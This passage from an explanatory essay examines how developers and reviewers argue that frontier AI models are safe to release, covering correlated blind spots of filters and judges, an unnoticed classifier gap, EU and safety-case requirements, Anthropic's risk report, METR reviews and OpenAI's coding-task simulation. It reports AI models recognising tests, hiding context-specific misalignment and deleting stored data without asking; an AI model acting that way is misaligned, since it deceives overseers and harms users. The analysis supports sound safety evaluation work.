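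This saving depends on the filter catching the model's own rare harmful replies as reliably as it catches the 300 examples. If the filter and the judge are similar language models, they may miss the same kinds of harmful replies. The judge would then pass those replies in the test and the filter would pass them in use, so both sets of figures would look excellent despite the missed replies.

A safeguard can also stop working without anyone noticing. A commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), reports that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers and revised one of its risk ratings for chemical and biological weapons. Measuring a filter's miss rate before release would not have revealed that gap. To detect one, the developer would have to keep sending known harmful examples through the live system and check that the filter blocks them.

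### What regulators and safety case templates ask for

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models. It asks developers to use evaluation methods, such as red teaming and simulations, that are at least state of the art, and in most cases to involve independent outside evaluators. It also asks them to estimate the probability and severity of each major risk and compare these estimates with acceptance criteria that include a safety margin.

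That sounds close to the worked argument, but the code lets developers express the estimate in words, so either a probability or a risk score of "moderate" can satisfy it. An estimate from an output distribution would fit the code's requirements, particularly that test results hold outside the test, but it is not mandatory.

Published templates for safety cases also do not require a harm rate over ordinary use. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out an argument from inability. The developer identifies ways a model could assist a cyberattack, chooses test tasks that stand in for them, and shows that the model cannot do the tasks. If the argument holds, it hardly matters how often people try to use the model for an attack. But developers cannot use this argument for a model like GPT-6 Astra, which reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability,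 at which OpenAI's own rules require safeguards even for use inside the company.

For capable models, the developer has to argue from safeguards instead. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues have a red team measure how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards. The developer then uses a quantitative model to estimate how many would-be attackers that effort would deter. This fills the gap that sampling leaves under the fifth assumption, and it uses the red team's results numerically without assuming that the team's prompts are typical.

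### How a real risk report compares

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains one of the most developed public arguments of this kind. Its section on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, rests on eight claims. These include that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can use covertly, and that severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely to have gone undetected. Anthropic bases the latter on experience with earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately trained models badly, how it trained the current models, and its tests of their alignment. Other claims concern whether safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if the models were misaligned.

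Anthropic's argument resembles the worked argument in relying on safeguards where evidence about the model runs out, and it shares some of its limitations. Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which would undermine the assumption about realistic prompts. It also acknowledges that some misalignment may appear only in particular contexts and be hard to find, like the trigger phrase that a thousand test prompts miss. The main difference is that Anthropic states likelihoods in words such as "unlikely" and "somewhat likely", so a reader cannot multiply them or calculate how much one failed assumption would change the conclusion.

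In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, as a best guess, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

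Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions.

Their doubt about detecting a higher risk matters most for any assurance argument. In the worked argument, the developer can calculate how likely a dangerous model is to pass, because a model exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of producing 90 million clean samples. The developer has no comparable figure for how likely a misaligned model is to pass an alignment assessment. Limited ability was a sound reason for confidence in July 2026, but that reason becomes weaker as models become more capable.

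METR's other reviews also judge a conclusion separately from the support for it. In March, METR agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, partly because the public had used the model for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence nobody has before a release. In May, METR (2026) found that another Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of AI automating research. By November, with much greater access to Anthropic's information, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of July 15 were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

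Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is premature to talk about auditing companies' safety claims, because companies don't make structured, standardised claims that an outsider could cleanly verify or refute, and it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught their models to do well on alignment tests. An outsider could at least refute a claimed harm rate if the company specified the prompts, judge and sample size. After release, anyone with access to the traffic could count harmful outputs to check the claim.

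### Has anyone released a model on such an estimate?

No developer appears to have publicly treated an estimate of a model's output distribution as enough to justify a release. OpenAI has come closest, with the simulation of its staff's coding tasks. It took 54,218 past tasks, kept each conversation up to the last turn, and had GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each complete that turn with simulated tools. An automatic monitor graded the results from 0 to 4 for misaligned behaviour. Level 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking.

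Astra received 34 flags at level 3 (0.063%) and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 (0.135%). If the tasks were independent, the 95% interval for Astra would run from about 430 to 880 flags per million tasks. The simulation was fairly realistic. A judge mistook the simulated version of a task for the real one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. Astra's reasoning showed signs of recognising a test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. The difference between the models persisted when OpenAI excluded every task where either model showed such signs.

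OpenAI cites this comparison among the main safety findings for the launch. It used the figures alongside red teaming, other alignment tests and monitoring after release, chiefly to show that Astra had improved on its predecessor. It describes the simulation as an additional signal about use inside the company, not a direct measure of safety for the public, whose tasks differ from those of OpenAI's staff.

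The monitor never gave Astra a level 4, the rating for behaviour that forms part of a broader misaligned plan. With 54,218 tasks, the rule of three puts the upper limit for such behaviour at about one in 18,000 tasks, even if the monitor misses nothing. That limit is roughly 1,700 times the rate in the worked argument.
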